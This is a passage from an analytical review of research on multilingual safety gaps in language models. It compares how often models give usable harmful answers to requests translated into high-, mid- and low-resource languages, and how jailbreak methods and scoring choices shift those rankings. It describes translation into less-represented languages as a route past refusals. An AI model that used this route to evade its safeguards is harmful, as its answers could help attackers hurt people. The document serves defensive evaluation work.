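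The peak should also move from one model to the next. The formula uses a language's share of web text, but competence presumably depends on the amount of text a model has read. Suppose that a developer trains a new model on ten times as much text in the same proportions, and that competence depends only on the amount. The midpoint for competence, c, then drops from −3 to −4. What happens to the peak depends on how far the refusals improve:

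- If the refusal midpoint stays at −1, the peak moves to about 0.003% of web text and rises from 0.78 to 0.91.
- If the refusal midpoint also drops by one, to −2, the peak moves to 0.001% and its height stays the same.
- If the refusal midpoint drops by two, to −3, the peak moves to about 0.0003% and shrinks to 0.53.

Improving multilingual ability alone therefore makes the problem worse and moves it into languages with less training text. The languages that drew the most usable harmful answers from a 2023 model are a poor guide to which languages do so in a 2026 model.

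Real competence and refusal curves may differ in steepness, which would shift the peak away from the exact halfway point. There would still be only one peak if both curves were logistic. Irregular curves could produce several, and Swahili's odd results suggest that real curves are irregular.

### When ability and refusal are not independent

Multiplying C by 1 − A assumes that competence and refusal are independent. They are probably linked, because a model has to understand a request to recognise it as harmful, so it may be most likely to refuse the requests it understands best.

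Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in a language it half understands (the numbers are invented). Of the 50 it understands, it refuses 40 and answers 10 competently. Of the 50 it doesn't understand, it refuses 10 and answers 40 with nonsense. The formula multiplies the share of requests it didn't refuse (50%) by the share it was capable of answering (50%) and gives 25%, but only 10% of the requests received a competent answer.

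The formula can also underestimate the harm if a model is most competent on the requests it refuses least. This may happen when simple requests are easy to answer and look innocent, while technical ones are hard to answer and obviously dangerous.

Some refusals also result from poor ability, such as GPT-4's replies that it did not understand the language. Such replies could make the refusal rate rise again in the rarest languages, whereas the logistic curve falls towards zero.

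A study can avoid the assumption by labelling each answer and counting the usable ones. The assumption is harder to avoid when only separate averages for refusal and quality are available.

### Six older models in eight languages

In *A Framework to Assess Multilingual Vulnerabilities of LLMs*, Tang, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate a set of English requests into seven other languages. They combined the requests with three kinds of jailbreak wording and sent them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, two sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for rejection (whether the model refused), relevance to the request, and legality, and the team published separate averages.

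Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave fewer refusals in low-resource languages, but also fewer relevant replies. GPT-4's rejection score was 0.89 in English and 0.27 in Sinhala, while its relevance score fell from 0.54 to 0.14. They concluded that the weaknesses in low-resource languages may pose little risk, because the replies are often incoherent. This supports the claim that usable harm falls when training data is scarce, but they didn't combine the two scores or look for a peak at middle levels of data.

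Multiplying relevance by the share of requests not refused gives a rough estimate of usable harm. For GPT-4 in English, this is (1 − 0.89) × 0.54, or 0.06. The products in the next table come from this calculation, not from Tang and colleagues. The language groups are the usual ones based on Common Crawl.

| Language | Group | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
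| English | high | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Chinese | high | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Korean | mid | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Thai | mid | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Hindi | mid | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bengali | low | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Javanese | low | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Sinhala | low | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

GPT-3.5 shows the clearest rise and fall. Its products increase from 0.05 in English to 0.18 in Hindi, stay nearly as high in Bengali and Javanese, and drop sharply in Sinhala. GPT-4's products follow a similar but flatter pattern, with Thai and Javanese tied for the highest. Gemini 1.5's barely change, because it refused 84% to 91% of requests in every language and its relevance stayed high. Llama 2 13B's products are highest in Chinese and Korean and low in Thai and all three low-resource languages. This fits the crossover, since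 a model that needs more text to become competent should peak in better-represented languages.

Llama 3 8B's products simply fall, from 0.14 in English to nearly zero in Sinhala. However, its relevance score in English was only 0.18, well below the 0.65 of the older and smaller Llama 2 7B, which suggests a problem with the set-up or the scoring.

The biggest weakness of these products is that the judge scored relevance for refusals as well as answers. GPT-3.5 refused 94% of the English requests and had a relevance score of 0.89, so most of that score must have come from refusals. The products should use the relevance of only the replies that were not refusals, which Tang and colleagues did not publish.

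The average amount of relevant, unrefused content still has an upper limit, because it can't exceed either the share of requests the model failed to refuse or the average relevance of all replies. For GPT-3.5, that limit is 0.06 in English, 0.04 in Sinhala, 0.32 in Hindi and 0.39 in Bengali, though the true values for Hindi and Bengali could be as low as zero. GPT-3.5's usable harm was therefore low at both ends of the training-data range, however the judge treated refusals. It may have been higher in between, but only a count of the usable answers could establish that. The limits for GPT-4 are less informative, at 0.11 in English, 0.36 in Javanese and 0.14 in Sinhala.

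The drop at the end also depends on Sinhala alone, which had the worst measurements. Native speakers rated the translated Chinese prompts 4.7 out of 5 and the Sinhala ones 3.4. A bad translation of the request can make a reply look irrelevant even if the model knows the language well. For GPT-4, the judge's rejection scores correlated with human scores at 0.93 in Chinese and 0.55 in Sinhala. For Llama 3, the Sinhala correlation was 0.21. Llama's Sinhala replies were often nonsense or repeated the question, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the judge sometimes scored the repetitions as refusals.

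The requests and the language groups also have problems. One of the six categories was political campaigning, with questions such as how to use big data in a campaign strategy. Gemini refused 58% of these and almost everything in the other five categories, so much of its apparent harm may be ordinary campaign advice. Tang and colleagues wrote that they grouped languages as high-, medium- or low-resource by number of speakers, but they placed Bengali below Thai, which has less than a quarter as many speakers, and put Hindi in the high-resource group. With their groups, GPT-4's average product is 0.11 in high-resource languages, 0.15 in mid-resource ones and 0.14 in low-resource ones. With the groups in the table, it is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.14. In both cases, the difference between mid- and low-resource languages is too small to mean much.

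All the products are also below 0.25. Even if the humps are real, humps this low could appear in a model that needs no more data to learn to refuse than to become competent. Tang and colleagues' results therefore fit both the crossover and a model with no lag.

### Which languages to protect first

The crossover suggests that developers should start with languages that have somewhat more training data than the least-represented ones, which would come first if harm rose steadily as data became scarcer. Refusing more requests reduces usable harm only to the extent that the model's answers would have been competent. In the first worked example, raising the refusal rate by ten percentage points removes 8.8 points of usable harm in a language with 0.01% of web text, but only 1.2 points in one with 0.0001%. In a language with 1%, nearly every answer is competent, but the model already refuses 88%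 of the requests, so there is less usable harm left to remove.

Safety training may also work better in mid-resource languages, since *The Language Barrier* found that it achieved little in low-resource ones. The same number of training examples might therefore change the model's behaviour more, and prevent more harm, in a language it already knows fairly well.

This is a better argument for protecting ordinary speakers than for stopping attackers. In the worked example, if a developer eliminated usable harm in languages with 0.01% of web text, the rate would still be 49% in languages with ten times as much text or a tenth as much, and an attacker could switch to one of those. To bring the rate below 10% everywhere, the developer would have to improve refusals in languages with between 0.0001% and 1% of web text.

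The crossover also makes it risky to improve a model's command of a language without improving its refusals. Adding a lot of ordinary text in a rare language, with no safety examples, could move that language towards the peak of usable harm. In the worked example, raising a language's share from 0.0001% to 0.01% lifts competence from 12% to 88% and usable harm from 12% to 78%, while the refusal rate rises only from almost nothing to 12%. It would be safer to add safety examples along with the ordinary text, as SeaLLM's developers did for Southeast Asian languages.

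Developers have less need to choose between languages if making each one safer takes little work. Aziz and colleagues adjusted models' internal activations as they generated text, without retraining, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of six low-resource languages. The average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The models still answered many harmful requests, but a developer could collect 64 examples in each of many languages.

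A developer who has to choose which languages to protect first can make two mistakes, with different consequences. If usable harm is greatest at middle levels of training data, starting with the rarest languages means spending money where the model's harmful answers were mostly useless anyway, although the next model may write those languages well enough to make the work worthwhile. Starting with the middle languages leaves the most dangerous ones open to anyone with a translation program if usable harm instead rises steadily as training data gets scarcer.

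## The view that training data no longer sets the order

The third view is that a language's share of the web no longer roughly predicts how much usable harm models produce in it. It should if usable harm rises steadily as training data falls, or peaks somewhere in the middle, as the other two views hold. On this third view, the order that researchers found in 2023 came from a few models and a few sets of requests. Developers have since added languages and safety training in different ways, so each model now has its own weak languages. The ranking of languages should then differ between models, and one model's ranking should change when the test changes.

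### Sixteen models and 1.9 million answers

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, put the MultiJail requests in ten languages to 16 models from five companies. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations, and sent every request to each configuration ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. A judge model, GPT-5.2, scored the answers from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or below as unsafe.

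An unsafe answer can have several causes. To separate them, they used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the model is the pupil, the request is the question, and a safe answer counts as correct. There are four main parameters:

- θ is how reliably a model answers safely overall.
- β is how hard a request is to handle safely in English.
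- γ is how much harder a language makes requests in general.
- τ is how much harder one request is in one language than β and γ would predict.

The chance of a safe answer is

s(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where s is the same logistic function as in the crossover formula. The extra term δ adjusts a model's reliability in a particular language, and α is how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.

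Suppose α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 1 (the numbers are invented). In English, where γ, τ and δ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe answer is s(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it is 82%. If one request is especially likely to get an unsafe answer in that language, with τ = 2, its chance of a safe answer drops to 38%. A second model with the same θ but δ = 1 in that language would answer an ordinary request safely 92% of the time, more often than in English.

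If training data set the order for every model, most of the differences between languages should be in γ, which all the models share. Differences in δ mean that the order of languages varies between models.

Estimating γ and τ separately requires some requests that are about equally hard in every language. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 that varied least, but the choice was imperfect. In a simulation based on their data, difficulty depended on the language for half of all requests and for 27% of the chosen ones. Their most striking result also appears in the raw rates, which do not depend on this choice. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language.

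| Family | Configurations | Unsafe answers, all languages (%) | Worst in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6 | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0 | 4 |

xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the lower rates outside English. A second judge model flagged signs that Grok had not understood the language in 4% of its Javanese answers and under 2% of its Swahili answers, and excluding those answers changed the rates by less than a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the models that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages.

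This is a problem for both other views, which assume that refusals become more reliable as training data increases. Grok appears to understand all four languages and to refuse least in the one with the most data. Zhang and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that companies may aim to balance helpfulness and safety differently.

The count of 22 makes the reversal look more common than it is. Changing a model's randomness setting hardly changes its behaviour, so configurations of the same model are nearly duplicates. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were worst in English. If the pattern held, four of those six must be Grok models. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, so its reversal depends on few requests.

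Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with XSafety, the set of requests from *All Languages Matter*, and again found 22 configurations that were worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group, and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The researchers take the repeat as evidence that the reversal is not limited to Grok on one test. It is at least as good evidence that a model's worst language depends on the test, although they ran each XSafety request only once, and only four of XSafety's ten languages were also in MultiJail.

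They also found that language alone is a poor predictor of whether an answer is safe. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, a predictor that used only each language's average safety rate picked out the safe one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Their full statistical model did so 94% of the time. However, the language averages pool all the models, so opposite patterns in Grok and GPT partly cancel out. On their own, the GPT models were often worst in Swahili or Javanese.

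### Uncertain answers in low-resource languages

Resource level still affected how consistently models answered. Across the ten attempts at each request, models switched between safe and unsafe answers more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in better-represented languages. They were most consistent in English.

Two languages can therefore have the same average rate and still differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests in both. In the first language, it always answers the same tenth and never answers the others. In the second, it has a 10% chance of answering any request each time it is asked. After ten attempts per request, an attacker has answers to 10% of the requests in the first language, but to about 65% in the second (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real models are somewhere in between, but average rates probably understate what a persistent attacker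 could get in low-resource languages.

The parameter τ also tended to be worse in some of these languages. Among the requests outside the chosen 40, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to handle safely than in English, even after allowing for the language's general effect. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, so it did not rise steadily as the amount of training data fell. A few of the worst cases came from bad translations. In Bengali, for example, a request about car theft had become a question about warming up a car. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

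### What a jailbreak does to the order

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) compared six models in four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese), three mid-resource ones (Arabic, Turkish and Korean) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). They sent the models 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, first in plain form and then with two published jailbreak methods, one based on formal logic and the other on a standard adversarial prompt. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers at each resource level, calculated from their published rates.

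| Model | Plain requests | Logic method | Prompt method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 / 6 / 6 | 56 / 60 / 60 | 21 / 14 / 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 3 / 3 | 8 / 10 / 15 | 23 / 23 / 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 / 21 / 36 | 70 / 66 / 27 | 95 / 91 / 72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 / 9 / 30 | 54 / 56 / 39 | 97 / 94 / 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 36 / 50 | 65 / 62 / 38 | 93 / 90 / 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 / 22 / 40 | 60 / 55 / 43 | 43 / 86 / 85 |

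On plain requests, GPT-4o's rates ranged only from 3% in German to 8% in Bengali, similar to the small variation Tang and colleagues found for Gemini 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4's rates were highest in English and Swahili (6% each) and lowest in Bengali (1.5%). These differences amount to ten requests or fewer, too few to rank the languages reliably, but they show that neither model had a large weakness in low-resource languages.

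Unsafe answers have become much rarer since 2023. Atil and colleagues also put the AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, which gave unsafe answers to 0.8% in Bengali and 0.2% in Arabic, compared with 13.3% and 3.7% for GPT-4 in Yong and colleagues' study. The two teams labelled answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop in Bengali.

Atil and colleagues concluded that high-resource languages are safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In the averages, this reversal comes mainly from the four Qwen and Llama models. All four gave fewer unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones with the logic method, and three of them did with the prompt method. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not show the reversal with either method.

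The crossover can explain the reversal. When a jailbreak removes most refusals, the order depends on the model's ability in each language, as it did for Vicuna and TinyLlama. Atil and colleagues similarly suggest that models better understand the jailbreak's unusual wording in languages they know well. So in these four models, training data still seems to set the order, but a jailbreak can reverse it.

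GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence for the third view, because their results under the prompt method follow no obvious order. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but its rate was 45% in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili, one language from each group. GPT-4o's rate was 82% in Bengali, 5% in Turkish, and between 32% and 39% in Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Its rate in Bengali was low on plain requests, so testing only those would have missed a serious weakness.

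The ranking of languages also changed with the set of requests used. Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers less often in Swahili than in Bengali on plain HarmBench requests (17% versus 44.5%), but more often on AdvBench (36% versus 28%). Atil and colleagues left invalid answers out of these rates and had no Swahili speaker to check the judge's labels, so part of the change could come from the scoring.

### English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba

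In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) compared three languages in Nigeria and found a different pattern across them for almost every model. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests, more than half of them about specifically Nigerian situations, and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers labelled about 120 answers per model in each language for harmful content and comprehension of the request.

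| Model | Harmful: English / Pidgin / Yoruba (%) | Understood: English / Pidgin / Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60 / 48 / 25 | 68 / 52 / 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 / 46 / 11 | 82 / 50 / 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 / 28 / 1 | 99 / 87 / 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 68 / 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 / 23 / 41 | 50 / 55 / 72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 / 12 / 6 | 98 / 98 / 92 |

Harm fell from English to Yoruba for Aya 101, rose for GPT-4o mini and stayed low for Gemini. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, it peaked in Pidgin, between English, which they handle well, and Yoruba, which they can hardly handle. The samples are small enough that Llama's rise from English to Pidgin could just about be chance, but Qwen's probably isn't, and the drops in Yoruba are too large to be chance.

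Pidgin is not a mid-resource language, even though these peaks look like what the crossover predicts. Anyanwu and colleagues describe it as the major Nigerian language with the least support from language technology. Most of the models probably understood it better than Yoruba because it shares so much vocabulary with English. A language's similarity to a well-represented one may therefore matter as much as its own share of the training data. This fits the third view but is also consistent with the basic idea of the crossover, since a model can still be better at understanding a language than at refusing harmful requests in it.

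The peaks may also be a poor measure of practical help with crimes. On average across the six models, requests for harmful instructions succeeded equally often in English and Pidgin (27%). The gap between the two languages came from the other categories, such as stereotypes about ethnic groups, where the success rate in Pidgin was 44%.

Some of the comprehension scores are hard to believe, such as GPT-4o mini's higher score in Yoruba than in English. The model refused 47% of the English requests, and its English score may be low because the annotators marked many of those refusals as showing no understanding. They can't have done the same for Gemini, though, which refused 69% and still scored 98%. The harm labels are probably more reliable, since the annotators rarely disagreed about them.

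The Gemini results also depend on the choice of measure. Anyanwu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 55% of their Yoruba requests, the same as Faruna's figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Faruna measured refusals, and the drop from English looked like a failure of safety. Anyanwu and colleagues also checked the answers for harmful content and found less in Yoruba (6%) than in English (13%), so fewer refusals did not mean more harm in their test. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different versions of Gemini and different requests.

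### How ability and refusal have changed

Models have improved quickly in some of the languages they used to handle worst. The best-documented jump is an old one, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety and capability report released with the model. OpenAI tested its models on school science questions translated into five African languages. Some of the results follow, as percentages of correct answers.

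| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 76.9 | 58.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 65.8 |

The questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, so GPT-4 did little better than guessing in Hausa and Yoruba. It did nearly as well in Swahili as in English, which helps to explain why Deng and colleagues got so few invalid answers in Swahili. Swahili makes up a tiny share of Common Crawl, so this is another sign that web share is a poor guide to ability.

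Developers publish much less about refusals in these languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports harmless responses to 96.3% of harmful requests when developers use the model directly, and 98.5% in Anthropic's own app. Both figures are averages over Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is low-resource. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.8%, with minimal differences between the same seven languages.

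Anthropic tested Opus 5's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but the card gives no refusal rate for several of the 42. *AIR-BENCH Live* found no drop for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which is somewhat reassuring, but results from four languages can't show what happens in the rest.

### If ability spreads faster than refusal

The crossover formula shows what tests could miss by leaving out those languages. In the first worked example, the midpoints were c = −3 for competence and a = −1 for refusal. Both midpoints would fall if later models needed less data for competence and refusal. If competence spreads faster, c might drop by 2 and a by 1. If refusal spreads faster, c might drop by 1 and a by 2. The table gives the rate of usable harm in each case.

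| Share of web text | First model | Ability spreads faster | Refusal spreads faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.001% | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.0001% | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

In both scenarios, the peak moves to languages that make up about 0.0003% of web text, but its height is 0.91 if ability spreads faster and 0.53 if refusal spreads faster.

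In both futures, harm falls in every language with at least 0.01% of web text. A study limited to those languages would correctly show that the model had become safer in them. But in a language with 0.0001% of web text, usable harm rises from 12% to 87% in one future and to 44% in the other. Even when refusal spreads faster, the rarest languages can become more dangerous for a while, because the model learns to write them before its refusals extend to them.

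If refusal kept spreading twice as fast as ability, the two midpoints would eventually meet, and the peak would by then have fallen to 25%. After that it would shrink towards zero, and the differences between languages would become too small for most studies to detect. The third view could therefore describe the final stage of the crossover in models whose refusals extend at least as far as their ability. Grok's results would still need another explanation, because the formula assumes that refusals are most reliable in the languages with the most data.

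Two of the models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested illustrate the two futures. GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4 on the Yoruba science questions but refused only 1% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and 41% of its answers were harmful. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the Yoruba requests and refused more than half. Both models are now old, so they don't show which way current ones are going.

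### Closed models and open-weight ones

Most of the evidence for flat or reversed patterns comes from models available only through the developer's service. Critics of the third view can reply that small gaps in a few such models are weak evidence about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The four open-weight models in Atil and colleagues' study gave unsafe answers to 30–50% of plain requests in low-resource languages, compared with 3–6% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all six models, lower general accuracy in a language was associated with more unsafe answers to plain requests (a rank correlation of −0.70). Aya 101 and both Llama models refused none of the Yoruba requests in Anyanwu and colleagues' sample.

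Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues likewise concluded in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) that large gaps in ability and safety remain for many languages outside a small, globally dominant group. Zhang and colleagues left out open-weight models to save money and mostly tested cheaper versions of the closed ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, so their results don't directly show how open-weight models or the companies' best models behave.

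The reply is a strong argument against the claim that training data has stopped mattering in general. It is weaker as a claim about all open-weight models, because some of them also have small gaps, as Neuwinger and colleagues found for Qwen3.5-27B. Zhang and colleagues count DeepSeek as closed, but it publishes the weights of its main models, and it had one of the lowest unsafe rates in their study. A model's age and safety training may matter more than whether people can download it.

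Open weights also change who is at risk. An attacker who can run a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and then has no reason to translate anything. The most useful language to them is the one the model writes best, usually English. Ordinary speakers of Bengali or Yoruba, who use the model without retraining it, still face whatever gaps its safety training left.

A developer who accepts the third view can't use a table of web shares to choose which languages to protect, and has to test each new model. But they may not need to test every request in every language. Zhang and colleagues withheld one language at a time from their statistical model. Given a safe and an unsafe answer in the withheld language, the model still picked the safe one 87.5% of the time. Predictors based on each language's past record did no better than chance.

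## What counts as a harmful answer

The ranking of languages also depends on how researchers turn labelled answers into a percentage. Yong and colleagues labelled each of GPT-4's answers a success, a refusal or unclear, and there are at least three ways to combine those labels. The table shows the result of each for the study's four low-resource languages.

| Language | Not refused (%) | Successes, leaving out unclear answers (%) | Successes among all answers (%) |
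|---|---|---|---|
| Hmong | 95 | 86 | 29 |
| Zulu | 83 | 76 | 53 |
| Guarani | 82 | 47 | 16 |
| Scots Gaelic | 55 | 49 | 43 |

Every column is based on the same GPT-4 answers, but the ranking of the four languages changes with the measure. Hmong is the most dangerous by the first two measures. By the third, which Yong and colleagues published as their success rate, Zulu comes first, Scots Gaelic second, and Hmong third, with little more than half of Zulu's rate.

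The first column shows how often GPT-4 failed to refuse. The second shows how often it complied, counting only replies clear enough to label either way. The third shows how often a single request got a harmful answer. Only the third comes close to a rate of usable harmful answers, and it still depends on how much help an answer must give to count as a success.

### Leaving out irrelevant answers

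In 2024, *The Language Barrier* used a rate of the second kind. The researchers translated harmful requests from AdvBench with NLLB, an open translation model, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 then served as the judge model and sorted the answers into three groups. An answer was "harmful" if it engaged with the request and contained harmful content, "harmless" if the model recognised the bad intent and refused, and "irrelevant" if it was nonsense or missed the instruction. From these labels the researchers calculated two measures:

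harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all answers)

The name "following rate" is slightly misleading, because a refusal counts as following. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Unlike Tang and colleagues' relevance scores, though, the two measures fit together exactly. The harmful and harmless answers are all the answers that aren't irrelevant, so

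harmful rate × following rate = harmful ÷ all answers.

In Igbo, for example, GPT-4's harmful rate was 38% and its following rate was 72%, so it gave harmful answers to about 27% of all the requests (0.38 × 0.72). The last column below gives this product for each language.

| Language | Harmful rate (%) | Following rate (%) | Harmful among all answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38 | 72 | 27 |
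| Javanese | 34 | 79 | 27 |
| Hausa | 32 | 76 | 24 |
| Maori | 32 | 74 | 24 |
| Armenian | 26 | 82 | 21 |
| Luo | 28 | 75 | 21 |
| Urdu | 27 | 72 | 19 |
| Kamba | 28 | 65 | 18 |
| Halh Mongolian | 25 | 72 | 18 |
| Nine high-resource languages | 0–2 | 98–100 | 0–2 |

For GPT-4, the choice of measure changes the order within the low-resource group but not the gap between the groups. Kamba falls from joint fifth to eighth once irrelevant answers count, and Armenian rises from eighth to fifth. But even the low-resource language with the lowest rate of harmful answers has about nine times the rate of Russian, which has the highest rate among the high-resource languages. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages, even allowing for the many irrelevant ones.

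The paper's introduction reports that 35% of GPT-4's responses in low-resource languages contained harmful content, but the nine harmful rates in its table average 30%. Both figures exclude irrelevant answers. Including them lowers the average to about 22% of all responses, and the reported 35% is more than one and a half times that share.

### The same safety training on two measures

With a weaker model, the two measures give different results for which group of languages is worse. The researchers tested four versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in five high-resource languages (including English) and five low-resource ones. The first was the base model, trained only to predict text. They trained the second to imitate good answers, using safety examples translated into all the languages. They made the third by training the second further towards the kind of answer people prefer. The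 fourth was Meta's official chat version, trained on a much broader set of examples.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate: high / low (%) | Following rate: high / low (%) | Harmful among all answers: high / low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 / 80.4 | 33.0 / 24.8 | 26 / 20 |
| Imitation | 57.4 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 28.2 | 22 / 20 |
| Imitation and preferences | 66.0 / 78.0 | 33.8 / 23.6 | 22 / 18 |
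| Official chat version | 35.6 / 57.0 | 90.8 / 36.8 | 32 / 21 |

In all four versions, the harmful rate is higher in the low-resource languages, but the share of all requests answered harmfully is higher in the high-resource ones. The chat version has the widest gap on both measures. A researcher who reported only its harmful rates would conclude that harm rises as training data falls, but its share of all requests answered harmfully would lead to the opposite conclusion.

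The researchers found that safety training reduced the harmful rate less in low-resource languages. The official chat training lowered it by 41.8 points in high-resource languages and 23.4 in low-resource ones. Imitation training lowered it by 20.0 and 9.8 points, and adding preference training to imitation left it 11.4 and 2.4 points below the base model's rate. The paper prints each high-resource reduction as three points larger, apparently because the researchers subtracted from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%, but correcting this doesn't affect the conclusion.

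In high-resource languages, the chat version answered 32% of all requests harmfully, compared with 26% for the base model, even though its harmful rate was less than half as high. Meta's training had also made it far better at following instructions, so it went off topic much less often. In low-resource languages, the following rate rose less, roughly offsetting the drop in the harmful rate, so the share of all requests answered harmfully stayed about the same.

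The last column is the product of the two average rates, which can differ slightly from the average of each language's product. The error is probably small. If both rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points across the five languages, the error would be at most one point, and the gap for the chat version is 11 points. The two-point gap for the imitation version is less certain.

The high rates are a bigger reason for caution. Deng and colleagues got unsafe answers from Llama2-chat to only 2.2% of their requests in high-resource languages, about a fifteenth of the share here. They used different requests, translations and labels, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Llama 2 results are therefore better evidence that the choice of measure can reverse the order than of how dangerous the model was.

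### Grading answers for quality

All these rates treat a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as equally harmful. To separate them, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a judge model grade each answer. The judge first decides whether the model refused. It then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, and a program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

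score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that isn't a refusal and gets 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.25 and 0.75, so it scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

The project grew partly out of a failed attempt to reproduce one of Yong and colleagues' results. Their paper printed the opening of an answer in which GPT-4, asked in Scots Gaelic, seemed to give instructions for making an explosive. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the same team sent GPT-4 that request. The answer began much like the published one, but the rest was so general that it would have applied to almost any building project. The team judged the attack "at best only partially successful".

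Yong and colleagues may still have labelled their answers correctly. A vague list of steps might well meet their low bar for success but get a low StrongREJECT score for lack of detail, so their 43% for Scots Gaelic can be right despite the disappointing answer. Souly and colleagues described the outputs they got as generally vacuous or incoherent, but one printed answer isn't enough to tell how many of the roughly 224 Scots Gaelic successes were equally empty.

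Souly and colleagues also checked whether their scores matched people's judgement. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers to harmful requests, obtained with 17 jailbreak methods, including translation into low-resource languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword search for refusals overestimated the harm by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The keyword search also put the jailbreak methods in the wrong order. For the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team ranked the methods by average human rating and by each automatic score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and −0.39 for the keyword search. Methods that drew more non-refusals by the keyword count tended to get lower human ratings.

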